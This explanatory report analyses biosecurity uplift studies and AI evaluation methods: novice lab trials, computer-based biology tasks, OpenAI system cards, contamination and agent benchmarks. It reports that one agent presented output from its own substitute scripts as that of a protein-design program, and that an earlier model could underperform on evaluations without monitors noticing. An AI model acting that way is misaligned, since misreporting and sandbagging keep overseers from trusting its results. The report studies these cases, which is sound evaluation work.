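The first bracket is the gain from the newer model, and the second is the gain from code execution. Comparing only the old model without code execution to the new model with code execution gives the total gain, but not how much came from each change.

More accurate advice produces uplift only if a novice asks for it, recognises that it is good and carries it out.

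Other evidence on newer models is mixed. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. But *BenchBench-Cloning*, an October 2026 benchmark, shows that they still cannot reliably design a complete cloning experiment. GPT-6 Astra, the best system tested, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that ask for a full protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it failed to solve 14 of those 50 tasks. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check, and few came from missing basic knowledge. Choosing from a small supplied set, as participants did in the trial, is much easier, so 2026 models may well get that right and still fail at whole designs.

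Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for late 2026. The first one cost $1.9 million, but Righetti writes for METR that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Adding a group that uses the same model without tools should also be straightforward, but splitting the same number of participants into more groups would reduce the already low statistical power.

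### Hands-on skill or wrong advice?

The reanalysis bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Better software will not help novices much if they fail because they lack tacit knowledge, but a model that can check its own calculations might help if they fail because of wrong advice.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the trial as evidence for the physical barrier. It contrasts the result with a study in which models greatly helped novices with computer-based biology questions, and concludes that the intellectual obstacles are falling faster than the physical ones. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports this reading because a video can show a technique that text describes badly.

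However, the trial tested more than physical skill. In the cloning task, 31 people went wrong on the computational part and 17 failed after getting it right. The cell culture results do not fit the tacit-knowledge account well either. The researchers had expected this task to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded anyway, and the models seemed to help most on this task.

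In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their SecureBio colleagues go further, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a defence. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

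The physical work remained a barrier in the reanalysis, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed perfect advice, and had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those 29, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. Better advice on this subtask could therefore have at most doubled the success rate, and probably would have raised it less. Participants would still have had to produce the virus, which only 18% of the model group managed.

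The two explanations also overlap. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. An expert would have spotted many of the wrong designs, so the same mistake by a model sets a novice back more. Code execution could catch some errors before the user sees them, but not a contaminated sample.

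### How others reported the null result

Accounts of the trial generally give the success rates correctly, but they differ in which conditions they report. None of the four below states whether the models could search the web or run code.

| Account | Wording of the result | Uncertainty | Safeguards switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | "no statistically significant difference" | Calls the intervals wide | In a note |
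| *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* | "less useful than expected" | Says only that the difference was not significant | Yes, for some models |
| *From Protocol to Pipette* | "did not significantly improve completion" | Mentioned for the 1.4 estimate | Not mentioned |
| Hindustan Times | "no significant uplift" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The otherwise careful Hindustan Times article explains that newer models had appeared since the trial and quotes Righetti's warning not to dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. But it does not mention that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, so a reader could easily take "no significant uplift" to mean that the models did not help. *From Protocol to Pipette* conveys the uncertainty, but it describes the 1.4-fold estimate as progress through steps, when the paper gives it for success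 at a typical task.

Torres told the same newspaper that the result should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. In his post for METR, Righetti writes that it suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He adds that the trial may understate what models can do outside it and should not be the only basis for policy.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the trial's results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left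 it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the results of a repeat of the trial in 2026, with updated models but the same design, tasks and sample size. The median forecast for the model group was 7%. The question did not specify tools, so the forecast does not show what respondents would expect from an agent or a model with code execution.

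## The 2026 study of novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. It came out eight days after Active Site published its laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift on work that also took manual skill. The two results do not contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of work. The 4.16 figure is easy to misread, and it depends on a comparison group that had to avoid the AI features now built into web search.

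### Two groups of novices and eight benchmarks

The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had mainly non-science backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using the internet alone, so the study could compare each person's performance in both conditions, though on different questions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single long task. Some people in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts.

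The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Six are sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses. The other two involve longer work. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, designed for AI agents, supplied three coding tasks, and Long-Form Virology is a six-part design exercise. Participants had 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. They recorded their best answer every half hour and could stop if they had made no real progress since the previous entry.

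### Which tools the participants' models had

In the model condition, participants used a platform that offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of their messages. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Participants could also send Gemini Deep Research one request an hour, and they used it in 37.5% of tasks.

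Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the ordinary chat models could search the web or run code. They describe Deep Research as a model with internet access, which suggests that the others had none, and one participant complained that the models lacked internet access. Another participant, working on a coding task, found the models useful for conceptual questions but "not for calculations". Those models may have lacked code execution, or they may have had it and used it badly. Developers who connect to models through an API usually have to switch on search and code execution, so most of the conversations were probably chat-only.

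The model condition therefore mixed tasks done with and without Deep Research, a separate product that provided retrieval. Participants used it in about three tasks out of eight. Because they chose when to use it, the study cannot show how much it contributed.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjusting for variability. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. The novices with models were right about three and a half times as often, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. With a baseline of exactly 5%, this means an accuracy between 12% and 27%.

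Novices seldom succeeded without models, so reading the odds ratio as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the gain only slightly. *From Protocol to Pipette* reads it this way when it repeats the result as "roughly 4x more accurate", and Zhang and colleagues use the original wording in their conference abstract too.

The average scores on individual tasks also differ a great deal from one another:

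| Task | Internet alone | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | +0.226 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | +0.309 | 4.0 |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 0.167 | 0.778 | +0.611 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 |

It is hard to score well on the first two tests because a person must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get a question right. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and far less often with ten, so a score of 0.051 does not mean that the internet group knew nothing. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer would need to become correct. Answers from the group with models needed fewer changes at every checkpoint, so the strict marking did not create the gap.

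Only fifteen people attempted each coding task. The scores of 0.778 and 0.167 match seven successes out of nine and one out of six. If those were the counts, one more success in the internet group would have doubled its score. Both groups scored zero on another of the three coding tasks. The question sets produced many more answers, but all from the same ten people.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices using models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 0.277, while experts who could use the internet but not models scored 0.222. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

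### Why Long-Form Virology showed no uplift

On Long-Form Virology, the group with models scored slightly lower than the internet group, which had no models (0.534 against 0.582). The difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 15 participants. With a sample that small, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from the models. The groups tied on the first part, the model group did better on the fourth, and the internet group did better on the second, third and fifth.

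Every participant started with the key published paper and had two hours to study it. The models did not receive it. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that this removed the literature search, where models would have helped most, and left people with the easier job of interpreting a paper they already had. One participant in the internet group similarly wrote that the task involved less searching than others and was manageable without a model. Scale Labs goes a little further in its summary of the study, saying that providing the paper "likely reduced" the benefit of the models.

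The explanation is plausible. Giving someone the key paper does what retrieval is supposed to do, so if the explanation is right, the models' advantage on other tasks would come partly from finding information. When the researchers ran models alone on Long-Form Virology, they gave the models web and tool access instead of the paper, and the models consistently found suitable literature. A participant's chat model may not have been able to do that.

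Another finding from the same study fits the hypothesis less well. After analysing participants' written notes, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models helped more by correcting major errors than by gathering information. Someone who already has the right paper can still make major errors, so the models should have kept some of their value on this task. Removing the search could eliminate the models' advantage, but it would not explain why the model group did worse, if it really did.

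Refusals are a rival explanation. Two of the four models that the researchers ran alone on this task refused most or all of the prompts. Participants used several of the same models, and a person whose model refuses to answer has only the paper and the internet, like the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happened to participants on Long-Form Virology. They do report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. But that figure covers all the benchmarks together and depends on what people chose to mention in their notes, so it could easily be high even if refusals were common on one task.

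The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions for the sixth part. That section accounted for three of the part's ten marking criteria, so the researchers scored participants on the other seven. The omission is a weaker explanation for the lack of uplift because both groups had the same incomplete instructions. It would matter only if models would have been especially useful for that section.

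The omission weakens the comparison between people and standalone models more, because the models were scored on all ten criteria. The refusals also weaken it, because each one counted as a score of zero. If two models scored 0.8 and two refused everything, the average would be 0.4, which is far from any model's actual score. The novices with models did beat the average standalone model on this task, but that is weak evidence of what the novices added.

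To test the literature-search hypothesis, researchers could give the paper to half of each group. If the models helped only the people without it, that would support the hypothesis. Adding a group with the same models plus web search, but no paper, would show whether web search can substitute for being given the paper.

### Why models often did better without the novices

On most of the benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the best standalone model outscored novices assisted by models. On a test of molecular biology methods, standalone models scored 0.492 and assisted novices 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, they scored 0.605 and 0.422. The novices had several models, the web and an hour and a half. For these tests, the researchers gave the standalone models each question without worked examples, using a standard multiple-choice program,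 and mention no tools. Better tool access is therefore unlikely to explain the models' lead.

A person improves on a model's answers only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, which gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model is right half the time and she rejects one in ten of its correct answers. She loses 5 percentage points, which she can recover by fixing one in ten of its wrong answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, rejecting one in ten correct answers loses her 8 points, and she has to fix 40% of the wrong answers to break even. The remaining mistakes are probably also harder for a novice to spot.

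The participants' notes and confidence ratings suggest that they found it hard to judge the models' answers. About 83% tried to verify the answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing them. When participants using models reported complete confidence, their accuracy averaged only about 45%. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some probably also asked the wrong question. One participant noticed that the models looked for the best answer when the task was to find every correct one. The standalone models, by contrast, had instructions to find them all.

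Comparing novices with the best standalone model is a little unfair to them, because participants had to choose a model in advance, whereas the researchers could identify the best one afterwards. Assisted novices scored about the same as the average standalone model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (0.413 against 0.411). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they scored higher than even the best standalone model (0.278 against 0.211), although a few participants had found questions from that test posted online in full.

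A system that needs less steering could therefore give more uplift even if the underlying model stayed the same. An agent that returns a finished answer leaves a novice fewer chances to spoil good work. If the novices had handed in the best standalone answers on the molecular biology test, their score would have risen from 0.253 to 0.492, above the experts' 0.325. Advice to paste in the full question and accept the reply would have been enough to achieve this, without an agent.

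Real projects would probably gain less than benchmark tasks. A benchmark question is fully written, often with the possible answers listed, so a model can start without any help. Someone with a vague goal still has to work out what to ask for, and an agent that misinterprets the request may spend hours on the wrong task. Still, a chat-based trial may greatly underestimate the uplift from a product that directs most of the work itself.

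### What "internet alone" now leaves out

The internet group could use websites and search engines but no language models. They had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Active Site went further by blocking models on participants' laptops and on the network, but four of the 76 people in its internet group still reported occasional AI use, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Zhang and colleagues could track AI use only on their own platform. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat because most of those on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. This pay arrangement also gave them little reason to persist with difficult sources, which may have lowered the internet group's scores.

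When search engines returned only links, a group with "the internet alone" worked much as people normally did. Search engines now show AI summaries, and people have to make an effort to search without them. A model with retrieval writes these summaries, which offer some of the help that the internet group lacked. One participant in that group wrote that the available sources were far too complex and that a model could have simplified the terms.

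A study with an AI-free comparison arm therefore measures the sum of two effects:

Measured uplift = (score with models − score with ordinary internet) + (score with ordinary internet − score with AI-free internet)

The first bracket is what the models add for someone who already uses ordinary web search, and the second is what AI features in search have already added. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the measured uplift was 0.277 − 0.051, or 0.226. If novices with ordinary search, including AI summaries, would have scored 0.12 (an invented figure), the models would add 0.157 and the AI features in search would account for the other 0.069. The ratio between the groups' scores would fall from 5.4 to 2.3. The study did not measure this middle score, so the real split is unknown.

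The two comparisons suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it would add to the search engines and chatbots already available, and comparing it with the AI-free arm will usually overstate that. A government needs the AI-free arm if it wants to know how far AI as a whole has expanded what novices can do. That arm also makes it easier to compare trials from different years, because ordinary search keeps changing.

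A comparison arm that keeps up with ordinary internet use can also be falsely reassuring. If free AI search improves as quickly as the newest models, each new model will show little uplift over what people already have, even as novices become more capable.

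## ChatGPT agent and the tool settings in developers' system cards

Human trials are slow and expensive, so before a release AI developers mostly test the model without human participants. They report the results in a system card, a safety report published at launch. The card for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, is a useful case because the product had many tools. It could research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's files from services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the launch as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that classification for biological risk.

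OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. The company reasoned that any single improvement might look minor, but enough of them would eventually cross the threshold.

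The classification triggered extra safeguards, but it did not measure uplift, and OpenAI did not attribute it to the agent's tools. Some earlier products had similar tools. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), for example, describes a product from that February in which an early version of the o3 model searched the web and ran Python. The individual tests give a better idea of what the tools contributed.

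### Results with and without browsing

For several tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which it had trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse.

| Test | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of a biological threat | Agent and o3, both with browsing | Both above 20% at every stage |
| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | Helpful-only agent with browsing | No higher than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
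| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Helpful-only agent with browsing | Highest of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Models with and without browsing | All between 63% and 80%, with some gain from browsing |
| Ten questions that need a literature search | Helpful-only agent in ChatGPT | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

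The tacit-knowledge test gives the clearest evidence about browsing. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific and never published them, so a model could not find the answer key online. OpenAI reports "some uplift from browsing", meaning that the model, working without a person, scored higher when it could browse. This is a little surprising because the questions were supposed to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedures or knew the right specialists. Either some of that knowledge is online, or searching helped the models rule out wrong options.

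OpenAI compared the agent on the protocol questions with a version of o3 that could also browse, so browsing alone can't explain the agent's lead. But the agent was a newer model and had more tools, and the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The virology result is also hard to interpret. Browsing may not have helped with questions that often depend on images and bench experience, or it may have helped while another change made the agent worse.

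OpenAI made a better-matched comparison on two tests of factual accuracy unrelated to biology. Because ChatGPT agent could always browse, the company compared it with o3 with browsing switched on, and noted that o3's previously published scores were lower because those runs had no browsing. With browsing, o3 scored 95.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 96.6% on PersonQA, which asks about people. The agent scored 91.4% and 94.3%. A reader who took o3's scores from its original card could have credited the new model with a gain that came from search. OpenAI says some of the agent's lost points on SimpleQA reflect flaws in the marking, which the agent's more thorough research exposed.

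### SecureBio's comparison with o3

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested the helpful-only agent through ChatGPT. They found it about as good as o3 on tasks where collecting and comparing sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot. One would expect this pattern if the tools caused the improvement, but much of the evidence for it comes from ten questions in World-Class Biology, a very difficult benchmark that SecureBio built with highly experienced biologists.

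SecureBio chose those ten questions because they depended on a thorough literature search and o3 usually got them wrong. If the agent had only o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have got four or more right about 5% of the time, so luck probably does not explain the whole gap. A bigger problem is that SecureBio may have picked the questions using the same ten runs that produced o3's average. If so, some of o3's failures were bad luck, and o3 would have done better in fresh runs. The agent was also a newer model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

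An unplanned change during testing hints at the scaffold's effect. By the time SecureBio reached two other benchmarks, on human pathogens and molecular biology, the agent had apparently stopped working through long chains of searching, reasoning and running code. It answered after a single step of about 15 seconds and scored lower than o3 on the 20 selected questions. The long chains had probably contributed much of the agent's earlier performance, though 20 questions are too few to show how much. SecureBio had therefore tested two rather different systems under the same product name.

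A tool may also be available but not work. In one of SecureBio's longer tasks, the agent could not install a protein-design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. In another, it had to write Python code to plan how pieces of DNA fit together, and it got a perfect score in nearly every run. Both tasks count as tool-enabled, but only the second shows what the agent could do with a working tool.

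OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. The agent did better on knowledge questions than on tasks that required it to act, where technical faults and incomplete answers limited it. The experts thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, but that its errors could still set a semi-experienced person back by months. These are opinions about uplift, since nobody attempted the same work without the agent.

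### When a search finds the answer key

Test questions and their answers often end up online, in papers, code repositories or discussions. A model that can search may find them and score well without working through the problems, which evaluators call contamination.

Suppose a model can solve 40 of the 100 questions on a biology test by reasoning, including four of the ten whose answers are online. When the evaluator switches browsing on, the score rises to 46, although the model is no better at biology. If the evaluator removes the ten leaked questions, the model answers 36 of the remaining 90 correctly, and the score is 40% again.

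This correction is accurate only because the leaked questions were as hard as the rest. If the model could already solve eight of the ten, the cleaned score would be 32 out of 90, or 36%, and the model would look worse because removing those easier questions had made the test harder.

The results on the protocol questions changed in a similar way. In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI reported that helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert's 42%. By the time of the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI had done more to remove contaminated answers, and o3's score had fallen below the median expert's. The claim that o3 outperformed the typical PhD scientist on this test would therefore have held according to the first card but not the second.

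To detect contamination, evaluators can check a model's search logs for pages that contain the question or its source. They can then block those sites, discard the affected answers or turn browsing off. Blocking is imperfect because copies appear on other sites. OpenAI left browsing out of some of its charts. Its cyber tests used publicly available challenges, so it focused on results without browsing to prevent models from looking up solutions. Testing without browsing measures reasoning more cleanly but also removes the legitimate help that search provides.

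A realistic misuse test should let the model look up ordinary information, because an attacker does not care whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or found it. Contamination still matters, though. An attacker's own problem has no answer key, so a score that depends on finding one is weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem nobody has written up.

The protocol questions fall between these cases. They come from ProtocolQA, a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse, and OpenAI changed them from multiple choice to short written answers. Each question presents a published protocol with an error added, so a model with browsing might find the original and spot the difference. Search would give the same help to someone working from a bad copy of a well-known protocol, but not to someone whose experiment had failed for an unknown reason. Discarding every answer that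 used the original protocol would therefore understate how much search helps the first person, and keeping them all would overstate how much it helps the second.

### GPT-6 Astra's corrected score

More recently, OpenAI corrected a score on World-Class Biology. It had published a score of 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its main model from September 2026, based on SecureBio's evaluation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the company lowered the score to 59.2% on 30 October because Astra had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not.

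If nothing else changed between the two runs, search added 2.4 percentage points. That is much less than the gap between ChatGPT agent and o3 on the ten selected questions a year earlier. But those questions were chosen because they require a literature search, and many others on the benchmark may not require one. Newer models may also have learned more of the literature in training, which would leave less for search to add.

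This was a mismatch in the comparison, and Infobae does not suggest that Astra had found leaked answers. The correction makes the ranking of models fairer, but the withdrawn figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with web search.

Refusals can affect a score far more than that. On the day of the correction, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. On a test of biological risk knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 32 attempts at each question, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%.

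OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training might be masking. This raised Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the company's indicative High threshold of 80% for this test. The two earlier scores, from the same weights, did not exceed that threshold. Infobae reports that, after this adjustment, Rosalind-6 exceeded the High threshold on three of four evaluations.

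### The biological tests of GPT-6.2

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 and again classified them as High in biology and chemistry. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the company's own biology results as a slight decline on tests for the High level and a small net gain on tests for Critical, the level above. Among outside evaluators, SecureBio found both gains and losses, while Sequitur Research found large improvements.

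Sequitur's test differs most from a conventional question set. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model planned the experiment, operated the instruments, handled the samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no further guidance once a run had started.

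The simulation assumed that the model could use an advanced, well-funded laboratory with several support resources. Hardly any novice has such a laboratory. A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include, and the Active Site trial showed how much can go wrong in a real laboratory. The test measures how much of a workflow the model can run by itself. It does not measure uplift, because no person worked with the model and there was no comparison arm. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would count as concerning.

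Two of OpenAI's internal tests are more exploratory. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model is given a hypothesis and some experimental background and estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The 21 results come from seven academics who had not shared them publicly, so a model could not look them up even with search on. With only 21 results, though, a difference between two models would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance.

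EUREKA-Bench tests how well a model invents and implements methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as estimating a protein's stability. OpenAI scores the accuracy of the predictions and the novelty of the method separately. Implementing a method requires running programs, so the model presumably has tools in this test. A model could take Bio-Probe in a plain chat window, so a gain on one test would not imply a gain on the other.

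OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would suggest ideas for biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in new and creative ways. The finding is relevant to that kind of user, but it is much weaker evidence of what a specialist could get from the model, because the prompts did so little to draw out its abilities.

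thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or otherwise. The idea is not far-fetched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when researchers pushed the previous Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. But that shows only that the earlier model could hide underperformance when pushed, not that the new one chose to underperform here.

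Another explanation is that GPT-6.2 improved mainly at long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work in a terminal. That fits Sequitur's result. Knowledge tests may also have less room left to show progress. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an earlier OpenAI model already outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge benchmarks. This lack of room would explain flat scores better than falling ones, however. A model that held back only on hazardous topics might also do well on Sequitur's harmless organisms. The published results do not show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to take flat scores on written questions as evidence that a new agent offers nothing more than its predecessor.

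### Which settings the accounts give

Readers need to know the tools, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards to interpret any of these scores. Accounts of the main tests vary widely in how much of this information they include.

| Test and model | Account | Tools | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty protocols, ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Browsing | Success rate per attempt | Helpful-only version |
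| Ten literature questions, ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Those of the product | Ten for o3, not stated for the agent | Helpful-only version |
| World-Class Biology, GPT-6 Astra | Infobae | No web search, after correction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 | Infobae | Not stated | Most common answer of 32 | Fewer refusals than Astra |
| Bio-Probe, GPT-6.2 | Turner | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
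| Simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra | Turner | Instruments and support resources | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threat ideation, GPT-6.2 Astra | Turner | Not stated | Open-ended sessions | Version without safeguards |

The scaffold is the hardest setting to define. "Browsing" can mean a single search or an hour of following references, and SecureBio's testers saw a change in ChatGPT agent when it no longer carried out long chains of actions. The number of attempts also matters, as does the way the final answer is chosen. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts, but if only its most common answer counts, it could get that question wrong every time.

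A precise description of the tools can also apply to only part of a result. OpenAI states in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models designed proteins using only reasoning and code, without specialised biology models to generate the designs. But specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests of proteins based on those designs. "Only reasoning and code" therefore describes the computer designs but not the laboratory results.

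### Tested systems and products with the same name

Pre-launch testers of ChatGPT agent had a more permissive system than customers got. The public version refused more requests, could not visit certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity, and had a terminal with restricted network access. Test scores from the helpful-only version are therefore closer to what someone might achieve after getting past the safeguards than to what an ordinary user would see. Similarly, in April 2026 SecureBio had about a week to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI had switched off the API's filter for biological content.

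Later products have also used one name for different models. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding agent. After that, a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either version. Comparisons between system cards can have the same problem. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

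On 23 November, OpenAI added a model called "GPT-6.2" to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that it is a version of GPT-6.2 Sol adapted for everyday conversation, and that the models in Work and Codex did not change. Sequitur and the two pandemic experts had tested Astra, so someone who reads about the simulated laboratory and then opens a chat with "GPT-6.2" is using a different model without the laboratory.

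Two models tested "with web search" can differ in how well they search, so the phrase does not describe a fixed condition. On OpenAI's internal version of BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, the new chat model scored 64.5% at its highest reasoning setting, while the previous one scored 54.4%. If the new model also scored higher on a biological test with search on, the reason could be better searching, better biology or both.

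GPT-Rosalind-6 is the opposite case, since it shares its weights with GPT-6 Astra but has a different name and refuses less. Customers can use it in Work and Codex, or through the API with separate approval, but not in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab. Infobae adds that OpenAI ran one of its tests, on genomic data analysis, in a different configuration from the one customers use. In that test, the single-attempt success rate rose from 16.7% for the previous Rosalind to 37.7%, but customers may not get the same rate.

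The High classification has spread beyond agents. OpenAI applied it to the reasoning version of GPT-5 "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family, including the smallest. The GPT-6.2 chat model has it too, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. In July 2025, the label applied to a product with a browser and a terminal, but it now covers chat models, coding agents and a restricted laboratory product, so it does not show how much any of their tools add.

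## AI agents that run biological software

Most of the tests described so far end in an answer that a grader can read. Other tasks require working software, such as a trained prediction model or a program that controls a laboratory robot. To build such software, a system has to write code, run it, inspect the output and correct its mistakes, often many times.

Evaluators cannot score this kind of work with chat-only tests. A model without tools can write a program but can't run it and fix the errors, so a grader sees only a first draft. If a person runs the program and pastes the errors back into the chat, the result depends partly on that person's skill and patience. If the task is to deliver a trained model, every chat-only system scores zero, however good its written answers are. Evaluators therefore give these tasks to agents with a fixed set of tools and usually a limit on time or computation.

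### The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for agents that run biological software. In the first, an agent divides a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and that fit back together. In the second, it writes a program for a liquid-handling robot. The third is a dual-use design problem that involves getting past a biosecurity check. This problem has no published solution, and the researchers withhold the prompt.

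The agents could run Python and shell commands in all three tasks. They also had web search in the second and third, and a robot simulator in the second. But agents may not use their tools well. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's o4-mini-high did worse in simulated tests because it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator.

A program marked each submission against fixed criteria and gave partial credit. Eight models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, and at least one year of molecular biology and two of Python. These experts had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

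| Task | Experts' mean score | Agents' scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Robot programming | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Dual-use design problem | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that all the tested agents outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. However, the scores exclude refused attempts. On the dual-use task, three models refused every time and a fourth refused about 90% of the time, so the claim rests on only four models for that task.

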